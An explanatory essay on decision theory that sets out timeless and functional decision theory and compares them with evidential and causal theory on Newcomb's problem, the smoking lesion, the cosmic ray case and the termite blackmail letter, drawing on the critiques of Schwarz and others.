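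Yudkowsky objects that Bob has abandoned the graph that correctly predicted a thousand games and adopted a different one only for himself. If graphs describe reality, he asks, "Why does Bob think he is a special case?" Yudkowsky says Bob is imagining a world in which one computation gives two different outputs, one in the simulation and one in the room. He compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 equals 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune.

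Bob has a reasonable reply to the charge of inconsistency. Someone who wets a sidewalk with a bucket is not revising her theory of rain. Bob can likewise accept the whole graph, including the logical node, and then set only his physical act at 8:00. This leaves the simulated choice and the contents of the box unchanged, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents the disagreement in this way, with CDT, EDT and FDT as three different operations on a graph of Newcomb's problem.

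Yudkowsky stresses that one can use his graphs to form beliefs without accepting his way of choosing. The calculator example strongly supports the claim that a good forecaster needs logical nodes, but it does not establish that an agent should evaluate her options by setting the value of such a node.

### The timeless decision procedure

That further step is what makes TDT a theory of choice. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* contains a version in one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". This covers every other run or simulation of the same computation. The procedure has four steps:

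1. Draw a causal graph that includes a logical node for the output of the computation the agent is now carrying out, with arrows to everything that depends on that output.
2. Take the starting state of the computation as known, which screens off whatever influenced the agent beforehand.
3. For each possible output, set the logical node to that output by hand and recompute everything downstream.
4. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

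In the notation used for the older theories, the expected utility of an output *a* is Σ P(*o* | do(this computation outputs *a*)) × U(*o*). Altair writes that a follower of TDT does what a causal theorist does, but treats the logical node as the decision. If Andy's computation outputs "only box B", the simulated Andy takes only box B, the experimenters fill it, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "both boxes", he gets $1,000. His computation therefore outputs "only box B", both in the simulation and at 8:00.

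Setting the node by intervention also prevents a bad inference. Yudkowsky's 2009 reply to Gary Drescher, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, discusses Drescher's example of an agent for whom act 6 is worth 6 and act 7 is worth 7. The agent knows that it always takes the best act available, so it might conclude that if it took act 6, act 6 would have to be worth at least 7. This inference goes backward from the output to the reasons for it. An intervention changes only what is downstream of the node, so the agent never makes the inference.

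Anna Salamon's 2009 post *Decision theory* describes another place to intervene, the agent's physical "innards". An agent who intervenes there also takes one box, because the predictor scanned the innards that make her do so. This works for Andy, whose simulation derives from his state at 7:00. It would not work for Altair's two machines in a prisoner's dilemma, because different people built them independently and altering one machine's innards has no effect on the other. The two machines are still connected through the logical node.

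### Testing the predictions

Yudkowsky also argues that only a follower of TDT can test her predictions by trying a different choice once out of curiosity. She expects $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 from two, and trying either will confirm this. Bob, who knows he will take both boxes, correctly predicts $1,000 for that choice and predicts $0 for one box. If he takes one box anyway, he finds $1,000,000 and must revise his predictions to $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both, even though two-boxers have always left with $1,000.

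A causal theorist who has not yet foreseen his own choice does worse. Suppose the predictor has filled box B on 63 of 100 occasions, and the theorist takes 63% as the chance that it is full. Yudkowsky offers him an extra button that takes both boxes and places a $100 bet, which returns $500 if box B is full. At 63% the bet has an expected profit of $215, so he presses the button. But the predictor leaves box B empty for people who press it, and he loses his $100. He can avoid this only by working out what he will do before he evaluates his options.

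Yudkowsky also describes a test that causal theorists would consider fair. An outside force that the predictor did not foresee presses the button for one box, and the player gets nothing, just as Bob predicted. Each side's test relies on that side's view of what it means to have chosen differently, so neither test can settle the dispute. Yudkowsky concedes that no observation could refute EDT, CDT or TDT, because they disagree only about the results of choices that the agent does not make.

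He similarly concedes that a TDT follower's computation has only one possible output, so all but one of the worlds she imagines while deliberating are logically impossible. But he claims that she does not yet know which ones, while Bob can see that his imagined world contains a contradiction. The difference is real but smaller than the charge of inconsistency first suggests.

Yudkowsky extends this view to a puzzle by the writer Martin Gardner. Box B is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large number on it. The player wins $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but cannot check whether it is. The predictor chose a prime only if she forecast that the player would take box B alone. Gardner thought it obvious that nobody can turn a composite number into a prime by willing it. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change their own decision either, since it too is the fixed output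 of a computation. He proposes saying that a decision *determines* an outcome rather than *changes* it. On a timeless graph, the number the predictor wrote down depends on the player, but whether any given number is prime does not.

### What the manuscript leaves out

Yudkowsky gives no method for assigning probabilities to the outputs of computations, and says that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now. A distribution that fully obeys the usual rules of probability can't represent uncertainty about a program's output because, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains, it must give probability 1 to every theorem, including the true statement of what the program outputs. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical conjectures and to the results of long-running programs, and refines them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical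 Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes its standard of good reasoning, which is that no betting strategy a reasonably fast program could construct should be able to exploit the reasoner. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory contains no useful estimate of how much computing a reasoner needs for a given task. Even perfect probabilities would not determine which arrows to draw between computations.

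Those arrows can be a problem when the predictor doesn't run an exact copy. A shortcut is fine if it provably gives the same result as the slower method, as Gauss's did for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, because the two can then share a logical node. A predictor who is only usually right is harder to place in the graph. She might simulate Andy in rooms with walls of many different colors, find that 999 out of 1,000 Andys take one box, and predict that he will too. Her computation differs from his, so the two can't share a node, but leaving them unconnected would wrongly imply that they are independent.

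Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast, with a probability of error attached. If the forecast is right 99.9% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $999,000 and taking both has an expected value of $2,000. He justifies the arrow's direction by noting that changing Andy would change the forecast, but changing the forecast would not change Andy. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool for related mathematical facts. In a causal chain from A to D, knowing A usually leaves some doubt about D, but in a chain of logical implications, knowing A makes D certain. His justification also depends on one party modeling the other, so it doesn't settle the arrow's direction for two friends who reason alike but not identically.

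Yudkowsky relies on a person to supply the graph. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* he says that inferring an unknown causal structure is extremely hard for a machine, and that adding logical nodes makes it harder. He argues that a causal graph of Newcomb's problem must nonetheless include the logical node to fit the problem's description, and he invites readers to send a different graph that fits the same facts.

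The manuscript also lacks the formal algorithm. A short chapter describes the decision procedure in words but postpones the exact version, because Yudkowsky wanted to add steps related to *ratifiability*. This is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice should still look best to someone who has already decided on it. Yudkowsky planned to justify the extra steps with a problem that showed why they were needed. The manuscript ends with the next chapter, on determinism and free will, and never presents that problem.

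## Newcomb's problem and the formula of functional decision theory

The 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares gives the exact formula that Yudkowsky's manuscript lacks. They wrote it in the same form as the formulas for EDT and CDT, which makes it easy to see how the theories differ. They also named the relation that connects an agent to her copies and predictors, and introduced it with another pair of calculators.

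### Subjunctive dependence

Two working calculators adding 6288 and 1048 should both show 7336. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behavior *subjunctively depends* on that function. The name refers to the subjunctive mood, as in "if the sum were different, both displays would be different". Neither system has to influence the other, as with the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune.

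Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays. Her notes depend on the display both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if it had displayed something else. She copies the sum rather than calculating it, so she does not neatly fit the definition about shared functions. The example relies on the looser idea that one thing would have been different if another had been. Coincidences do not meet even this looser condition. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one.

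In Newcomb's problem, the predictor corresponds to the second calculator. She uses some representation of the player's decision function, perhaps a mental model, notes on paper or a simulation, to work out what the function will return. LessWrong's entry on FDT explains that if she never errs, only two outcomes are possible. Either the player takes one box and she predicted one, or the player takes both and she predicted both. A less accurate representation weakens the dependence without removing it, though it is disputed which forecasting methods create it at all.

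Yudkowsky and Soares define functional decision theory (FDT) by analogy with causal decision theory. A causal theorist imagines a change in her act and its effects, and holds everything else fixed. A follower of FDT does the same with the output of her decision function and whatever subjunctively depends on that output.

### The three formulas

The three theories share a procedure. For each available act, the agent constructs what Yudkowsky and Soares call a hypothetical, a picture of how the world would look if she took that act. She works out the expected utility of each picture and takes the act with the best one. The pictures are like notes on scratch paper, and she does not have to believe them. The theories differ only in how she should draw them:

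- EDT(*P*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)
- CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(*F* = *a*))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *P* stands for the agent's beliefs, as a probability distribution over the variables in her model of the world.
- *x* is what she has observed, and OBS is the variable for her observations.
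- *a* is a possible act, and ACT is the variable for what she physically does.
- V is the utility of the outcome. E(V | …) is its average under whatever condition follows the bar, so it abbreviates the sum Σ P(*o* | …) × U(*o*).
- argmaxₐ means "the act *a* that makes the following expression largest".
- *G* is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which, and do(…) is Pearl's intervention.
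- *F* is the variable for the output of FDT itself, when its inputs are this agent's *P*, *G* and *x*. The paper writes it as FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) with the three inputs underlined.

The formulas for EDT and CDT are the earlier ones in new notation, with the agent's observations added. Under FDT, the agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, and her act and everything else downstream follow from it.

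The agent's observations also enter the formulas differently. In EDT and CDT, she conditions on what she has seen. In the FDT formula, *x* appears only in the name of the variable, so an agent who sees something different intervenes on a different variable. The difference has no effect in Newcomb's problem, where the player sees nothing relevant before choosing, but it changes the answer when she can see what the predictor did.

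*F* stands for the function's output on particular inputs, like the logical node in TDT. The predictor's forecast depends on the player's *F* because the predictor works out what the function returns on the *player's* inputs.

Both CDT and FDT idealize the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) makes this point about CDT. A detailed description of a machine contains transistors but no single node for its act. A graph that leaves out the transistors may also leave out real side effects, such as overheating during a long calculation.

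### How a model can contain its own name

The FDT formula looks circular in two ways. The agent's model contains a variable whose name includes a full description of that model, and a description that contains itself seems as if it should be infinitely long. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that it need not be. His recursion theorem shows how to build programs and data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, a technique that programmers call quining. An instruction in English can do the same thing:

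*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who carries out this instruction produces an exact copy of it. The instruction is finite because it contains a text and a rule for using that text twice, rather than a complete copy of itself.

The other apparent circularity is that the agent needs FDT's output to calculate that output. But she needs only a *variable* for it, just as the observer of the two calculators can have a node for a product she hasn't worked out. She sets *F* to each possible act in turn and compares the results. The actual value of *F* is the act with the best result.

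### The graph from outside

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a formula without the graph *G*. Setting *F* to "both boxes" means supposing that this function returns "both boxes" on these inputs, which is a mathematical statement. They therefore wanted an operator called *true*, which would take any sentence of logic or mathematics and revise the agent's beliefs to fit a world where it holds. The formula would then be argmaxₐ E(V | true(*F* = *a*)). Their example of the operator's use was the probability that the unproven Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false.

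Nobody knows how to define such an operator in general. Even in simple arithmetic, it is unclear whether 6288 + 1049 would become 7338 or stay at 7337 if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. So Yudkowsky and Soares required someone to supply a graph showing which variables depend on *F*, and applied Pearl's do operator to it. The graph's arrows specify what else would change if the agent's function had a different output, so she doesn't have to work it out.

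CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. No one has a comparable method for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also puts it first among the theory's open problems. The formula is exact given a graph, but it is unsettled whether anyone can define the right graph in general.

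One way to avoid supposing a mathematical falsehood is to read *F* more loosely, as the output of whatever procedure the agent uses. The agent then imagines having a different procedure, which is possible. Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that this reading suits most people, who don't know which function describes their decisions. This reading also seems to yield one-boxing, since a player with a different procedure would have given the predictor different evidence.

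The looser reading has trouble with copies. If a player had used a different procedure, her twin in another room would not have, so she loses her reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used some other function. They rejected it because she would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function had predicted the other one instead, which brings back the problem the variant was meant to solve.

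### A theorem about preferences

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT also shares a mathematical foundation with its rivals. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1999 that anyone whose preferences and judgments of likelihood obey certain rules can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Joyce left open how such a person should suppose that she performs an act. Supposing it by conditioning gives EDT, and supposing it by causal intervention gives CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that intervening on *F* is a third way to suppose the act.

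The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, doubts the claim about Joyce's theorem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that includes parts of his report, he points out that the theorem requires the agent's probabilities to remain coherent under the supposition. An agent who supposes that a function has an output it does not have, and still believes ordinary arithmetic, has contradictory beliefs. The theorem also requires that supposing an act makes the act certain. That holds in Newcomb's problem, but it fails where a different output would mean that the agent never faced the choice. A graph with half a dozen variables avoids this incoherence because it contains no arithmetic that could lead to a contradiction, but a complete set of beliefs would not avoid it. The claim therefore needs a proof that the paper does not give.

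### Eve, Carl and Fiona

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formulas to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. They use three characters, all with accurate beliefs about the problem. Eve follows EDT's formula, Carl follows CDT's, and Fiona follows FDT's.

Eve conditions on each act and gets the evidential theorist's figures, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. (The paper mistakenly prints $999,000 for the larger figure.) She takes one box unless she is already certain that she will take both, in which case the formula leaves out one-boxing and she takes both. Schwarz objects that this is an artifact, since many philosophers think conditional probabilities can make sense even when the condition has probability zero.

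Carl uses the causal theorist's graph, so he calculates that two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the probability *p* that box B is full. But Carl can follow this reasoning as well as the predictor can, so he should expect that she foresaw it. He should therefore put *p* at about 1%, which gives one-boxing an expected value of $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

Fiona's graph replaces the player's disposition in Carl's graph with *F*, which has one arrow to ACT and another to the forecast. She sets *F* to "one box", which makes ACT "one box" for certain. The forecast is then "one box" with 99% probability, and box B is full with the same probability. Next, she sets *F* to "both boxes" and recomputes the same variables.

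| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| Carl, who expects to take both | $10,000 | $11,000 | Both boxes |
| Fiona | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

Carl and Fiona agree on the value of taking both boxes and disagree only about one-boxing, which Carl never tries. Eve and Fiona calculate the same figures in this problem, but Eve gets hers from a correlation and Fiona gets hers from the arrows leaving *F*. If the correlation had some other source, only Fiona's figures would change.

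Data on other players could supply some of these numbers. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that an evidential theorist only needs to watch similar people face the problem and record what they do and what they win. A causal theorist needs a randomized experiment, in which an outsider assigns each player an act that the predictor could not have foreseen. Suppose half the players would have taken one box if left alone, so that box B is full half the time. The players assigned to one box then average $500,000, and those assigned to both average $501,000. The experiment shows Carl's $1,000 advantage but not the $979,000 gap that Eve relies on.

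No experiment can change the output of a mathematical function. The nearest practical substitute is to change how people decide before the predictor examines them. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) imagines a policymaker who could teach an entire population to follow one theory, and asks which theory would earn the most. If the forecasts stay 99% accurate after the training, a population of one-boxers averages $990,000 and a population of two-boxers $11,000, the same as Fiona's figures. If the predictor relies only on traits that the training does not affect, such as age or sex, the two-boxers average $1,000 more. One-boxers earn more on average as long as teaching one-boxing instead of two-boxing raises the chance of a one-box forecast by more than 0.1 percentage points.

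Sjölander's comparison gives a clear sense in which a one-boxing theory performs better, but it concerns what to teach people before the forecast. A causal theorist can accept every number in it, recommend teaching children to one-box, and still take both boxes once the predictor has gone.

### Dominance

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dominance argument for two boxes already assumes the causal theorist's way of imagining a different act. Their objection, which resembles Yudkowsky's complaint about Bob, is that a causal theorist imagines the agent's body doing something else while keeping the output of the agent's function fixed.

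Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine any such thing. When they consider what would happen if a two-boxer took one box, they imagine that her decision function returns "one box" and that she acts on it. They keep only the forecast fixed. This seems a fairer description of most versions of CDT, and it makes their picture less absurd, because a mistaken forecast is unusual but possible when the predictor is wrong once in a hundred times.

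The more important part of the reply is that every theory has its own notion of dominance. Dominance compares acts *while certain things stay fixed*, and the theories disagree about which things those are. Carl holds the contents of the box fixed. Fiona holds fixed the connection between her function and the forecast. Her version of the table therefore has columns for whether the predictor is right:

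| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is perfect, the right-hand column no longer applies and one-boxing dominates. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, neither act dominates, and Fiona must weigh a likely gain of $999,000 against an unlikely loss of $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares can truthfully say that she never takes an act dominated in her own sense, but Carl can say the same about his sense. So dominance can't decide between the theories, and Fiona's case for one-boxing still depends on her expected utilities.

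### Backward causation and the full box

FDT does not require Fiona to believe that her choice affects the past contents of the box. Nozick set aside influence backward in time when he introduced the problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) lists among the problem's agreed conditions that the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Neal, a statistician, takes both boxes against any predictor who could exist with today's technology. Fiona accepts the same conditions but takes only one box. Her graph has no arrow from her act to the forecast, because both depend on *F*.

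Suppose Fiona is about to take only box B when a stranger, whom nobody foresaw, grabs her arm and makes her take both. If she believed in backward causation, she would expect the million to vanish. Instead, she expects to be $1,000 richer, because the stranger has changed ACT but not *F*. Under her graph, the expected value is 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $991,000. She cannot arrange this herself, because the predictor would have foreseen a plan to hire the stranger.

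Critics may still find it odd that Fiona treats the output of a mathematical function as something to choose. Yudkowsky conceded that a follower of TDT imagines logically impossible worlds while deliberating. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent, Soares replies that every deterministic agent has to imagine impossibilities, so the dispute is about which ones to imagine. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because Carl's unchosen acts conflict with the actual state of his brain, which could have been different, while Fiona's unchosen outputs conflict with mathematics.

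Fiona knows that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full, but this doesn't give her a reason to take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Her confidence depends on her belief that *F* is "one box". To evaluate two-boxing under her own formula, she has to set *F* to "both boxes", which also changes the forecast, so she can't rely on that confidence and two-boxing is still worth $11,000. The higher value of $991,000, the same as in the accident, is the answer to Carl's question about changing ACT alone.

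She still believes that the box is full while she makes this comparison. The empty box is only a hypothetical, just as a mathematician can ask what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false without doubting the theorem. A causal theorist will reply that she has left behind $1,000 she could have taken, and that what would have happened under a different output is irrelevant.

Schwarz thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares made their position harder to defend by relying on ordinary English. If the box in front of the player is empty, the natural answer to "what would happen if you took only that box?" is that she would get nothing. Schwarz grants that another reading is possible when the predictor is very reliable. In his referee's report, he advised them to drop the claims about English and state that an agent should evaluate an act by supposing that FDT outputs it. This would not affect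 the formula, which contains no English conditionals. But Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to argue that causal theorists are answering the wrong question, rather than giving a false answer to "what would happen if".

### When the theories agree

The three formulas give the same result whenever the agent's act is correlated only with things that it causes, apart from *F* itself. In symbols,

E(V | ACT = *a*) = E(V | do(ACT = *a*)) = E(V | do(*F* = *a*)).

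The person with the umbrella is in this position. She has already looked at the sky, so her decision gives her no further evidence about the rain, and nobody has acted on a prediction of her choice. Conditioning on her act gives the same answer as setting it, because the act is correlated with the outcome only through its effects. Setting *F* also gives this answer, because *F* affects only her own act.

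Newcomb's problem meets the condition if the predictor guesses at random. At 50% accuracy, Eve and Fiona value one box at $500,000 and both boxes at $501,000, so they join Carl in taking both. The condition is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. At 50.04% accuracy, just under the threshold for one-boxing, the forecast correlates with the act, but Eve and Fiona still prefer both boxes, by $200.

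## The smoking lesion, the termite letter and mere correlation

Eve and Fiona both take one box in Newcomb's problem and both expect $990,000, so the problem does not show how EDT differs from FDT. The theories differ when an act is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's decision function, such as a gene she was born with.

### Chewing gum

Yudkowsky introduced a case of this kind early in his 2010 manuscript, directly after Newcomb's problem. A medical study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and its researchers publish these death rates:

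| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum kills the bacteria that form abscesses, so it helps people whether or not they have the gene. Chewers die more often only because the gene makes people both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Yudkowsky avoided the better-known example of smoking because smoking really does cause cancer, and people tend to reason toward what they already believe.

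His figures are slightly inconsistent, since no weighted average of 89% and 8% comes to 90%. If instead half the population chews gum, and 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene, then about 81% of chewers die of abscesses, against about 20% of non-chewers. An evidential theorist who doesn't know whether she has the gene compares these two numbers and avoids gum. A causal theorist puts her chance of having the gene at 50% whatever she does. She calculates a 48.5% chance of dying if she chews and a 55% chance if she doesn't, so she chews.

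Yudkowsky sides with the causal theorist here. Two-boxers then ask why he doesn't also side with her in Newcomb's problem, since the contents of the box are as settled as the gene. He replies by imagining that she can make an unbreakable resolution in advance. She would resolve to take one box before the predictor examines her, because that would cause the predictor to fill it. She would never resolve to avoid gum, because that wouldn't change her genes. So the two problems differ even by her own standards, though this doesn't yet show that she should take one box once the predictor has gone.

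### Louie's two possible algorithms

Yudkowsky also asks how such statistics could arise. In a population of causal theorists, everybody who had read the research would chew gum, so chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. He therefore supposes that people without the gene are evidential theorists, who avoid gum, and that people with it run a different algorithm, which returns "chew". If a man called Louie doesn't know whether he has the gene, he doesn't know which algorithm he is running.

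Louie's graph has two logical nodes, one for the output of each algorithm, and both have arrows to his choice. The gene has an arrow to abscesses and another to his choice, which it affects by selecting the algorithm he follows. It has no arrow to either logical node, because a gene can affect which algorithm a brain runs but not what that algorithm outputs.

Louie can consistently believe that he probably has the gene if he decides to chew, and that he would be no less likely to have it if his algorithm had returned "don't chew". An evidential theorist might think, "If only I had avoided gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene." This imagines Louie choosing differently while everyone else with the gene, who runs the same algorithm, still chews. Yudkowsky rejects it because, like Bob's reasoning about the boxes, it gives one computation two different outputs. If everyone with the gene stopped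 chewing when Louie did, avoiding gum would no longer be evidence of not having the gene.

If Louie has an even chance of having the gene, his chance of dying works out as follows:

- His algorithm with the gene returns "chew": 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%
- It returns "don't chew": 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

The second term is the same in both lines. It covers the case in which Louie lacks the gene, where the other algorithm makes his choice.

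### Fiona and the smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the smoking version, which they credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking does not cause it. Avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000, and smoking is worth $1,000 to someone who enjoys it.

Eve can reuse her beliefs from Newcomb's problem with new labels. "Both boxes" becomes "smoke" and the empty box becomes death from cancer, so she values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, and she refrains. Carl can relabel his graph in the same way, and he smokes. Fiona needs a different graph. In Newcomb's problem she drew an arrow from the output of her function, *F*, to the forecast. The cancer does not depend on *F*, so she draws no arrow to it.

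The case has a further complication, similar to Louie's. People without the lesion mildly dislike smoking and value it at −$1. An agent's preferences are among the inputs to FDT, so people with and without the lesion run functions with different inputs, the smoker's function and the non-smoker's function. Fiona cannot inspect her own preferences, so she doesn't know which function she is running, although her calculation uses the preferences she has.

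Suppose she has the lesion. Let *p* be the probability that she gives to having it, and *q* the probability that the non-smoker's function returns "smoke". She sets the output of the smoker's function and compares:

- Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of keeping $1,000,000, and the $990,000 is the expected value of a 99% chance. The two lines differ only by the $1,000 from smoking, which is weighted by *p*, so smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. If *p* is 20%, the advantage is $200. If Fiona lacks the lesion, she sets the output of the non-smoker's function instead. Smoking is then worse by (1 − *p*) × $1, so she refrains.

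Louie and Fiona use a method that suits any agent who is unsure which algorithm she is running. She sets the output of the function doing the reasoning, leaves the other possible functions alone, and weights the result by the chance that this function controls her act. If the function runs in several places, she sets its output in all of them, so she does not need to know where she is. Andy, the uploaded person who hears a recording about box B, can't tell whether he is the copy or the original. He sets one output for both and takes one box. Neal argues that this uncertainty would lead even a causal theorist to take one box against a predictor who simulates her thoughts, since she may be the simulation, whose choice does cause the predictor to fill the box.

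### When control is itself evidence

The chance of being in control needs care, because it may depend on what the agent is uncertain about. Levinstein and Soares discuss a case from James Joyce in which a citizen is aiming a gun at a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes people calmer but also makes their hands shake. Shooters with the lesion miss, which makes life worse by 30 units. Shooters without it hit their target, which makes life better by 10. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, compared with one in ten people without it. Two thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, so an evidential theorist values shooting at about −16.7 units and does not shoot.

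Levinstein and Soares point out that a lesion cannot change what FDT returns for given inputs, so if it affects people's behavior, it must do so by making some of them act regardless of FDT's advice. Suppose 80% of people with the lesion shoot automatically and 10% automatically hold their fire, with these figures reversed for people without it. The remaining 10% of each group do whatever FDT advises. Advising them to shoot is worth 0.1 × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10), or 0.2 units, so FDT recommends shooting. People who shoot still do badly on average, but most of them would have shot whatever FDT advised.

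This answer assumes that people with the lesion are no more likely than others to follow the advice. If they were over a third more likely to follow it, being in control would be a strong enough sign of the lesion that FDT would recommend not shooting. Levinstein and Soares accept that the answer can change if the details are filled in differently.

### A badly confused problem

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused" and discuss it only because of its place in the literature. Eve, who follows EDT, believes that smoking is a sign of the lesion. If everyone around her also followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no such correlation. Her beliefs can be accurate only if she lives among people who decide differently from her, and she must not know this or her own desires. Eells had already complained that the problem requires people not to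 know what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, say that an evidential theorist can "rightfully claim abuse", and advise philosophers to abandon the problem.

An evidential theorist can also justify smoking with the tickle defense, which Eells developed. She notices her craving for a cigarette (the "tickle") before she decides, and from it she can already infer that she probably has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so she may as well enjoy the cigarette.

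Eells extended the defense to people who cannot tell what their own motives are. They make a tentative decision, treat it as evidence about themselves, and reconsider, repeating this until the decision settles. However, he concluded that someone who reasons this way takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidential theorist who adopts this defense therefore loses the million dollars that made EDT attractive. Yudkowsky remarks that an evidential theorist would like to use the defense in the gum problem but not in Newcomb's problem, and would need a reason to treat the two differently.

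### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore looked for problems in which self-knowledge does not help. In one, an agent may take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If this happens, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose Eve is almost certain that she is the kind of person who takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had struck her, and she would expect to lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief about herself. Knowing her own inclinations hurts her, because that knowledge is what makes taking the $100 evidence of a ray. Carl and Fiona take the $100, because the chance of a ray depends neither on their acts nor on the outputs of their decision functions.

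An evidential theorist can reply that Eve has no reason to start with such a strange belief. The reply has some force, because Eve takes the $1 only if she is already nearly certain that she will. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she must give less than about nine chances in a million to being someone who takes the $100. With any less extreme belief she takes the $100, and that belief confirms itself too. But under EDT, two people with the same tastes and options can still take different amounts purely because they expect different things of themselves.

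### The termite letter

The other problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which holds when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, known for her honesty, finds out whether the rumor is true. She also predicts whether the homeowner would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

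- The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
- The house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

The letter explains the whole arrangement. Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the homeowner has received the letter. The predictor makes no threat, unlike the blackmailer in the same paper's mechanical blackmail problem.

Eve reasons that if she pays, the letter's truth guarantees that she has no termites, so she loses $1,000. If she refuses, she must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000. She therefore decides to pay.

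Now suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and compare two ways of responding to such letters:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Always refuses | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Among 100 homeowners like Eve, the predictor would on average send 99 letters and collect $99,000. One house would have termites, the same as if nobody had paid. Homeowners who would refuse to pay are no more likely to have termites than those who would pay. Refusal and termites are correlated only among people who receive a letter, because the predictor uses both termites and willingness to pay to decide who gets one.

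Carl refuses because paying has no effect on the termites. Fiona also refuses, but if she were asked, after receiving the letter, what would have happened had she paid, she would answer that the predictor would not have sent it and that the termites would still be there. Carl would answer that he would still have received the letter and lost another $1,000, which implies that an infallible predictor made a mistake. Fiona's graph has an arrow from *F* to the letter, because the predictor forecasts what her function returns, but no arrow from *F* to the termites. When she sets *F* to "pay" and then to "refuse", she gets the two average losses in the table. Eve treats the letter and the termites alike, because both are correlated with her decision.

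Soares and Fallenstein had published an earlier version with larger stakes. An AI system that trades stocks faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher sends it a letter on the same terms, asking for $100 million. A trader that always pays loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that always refuses.

### What an evidential theorist can say

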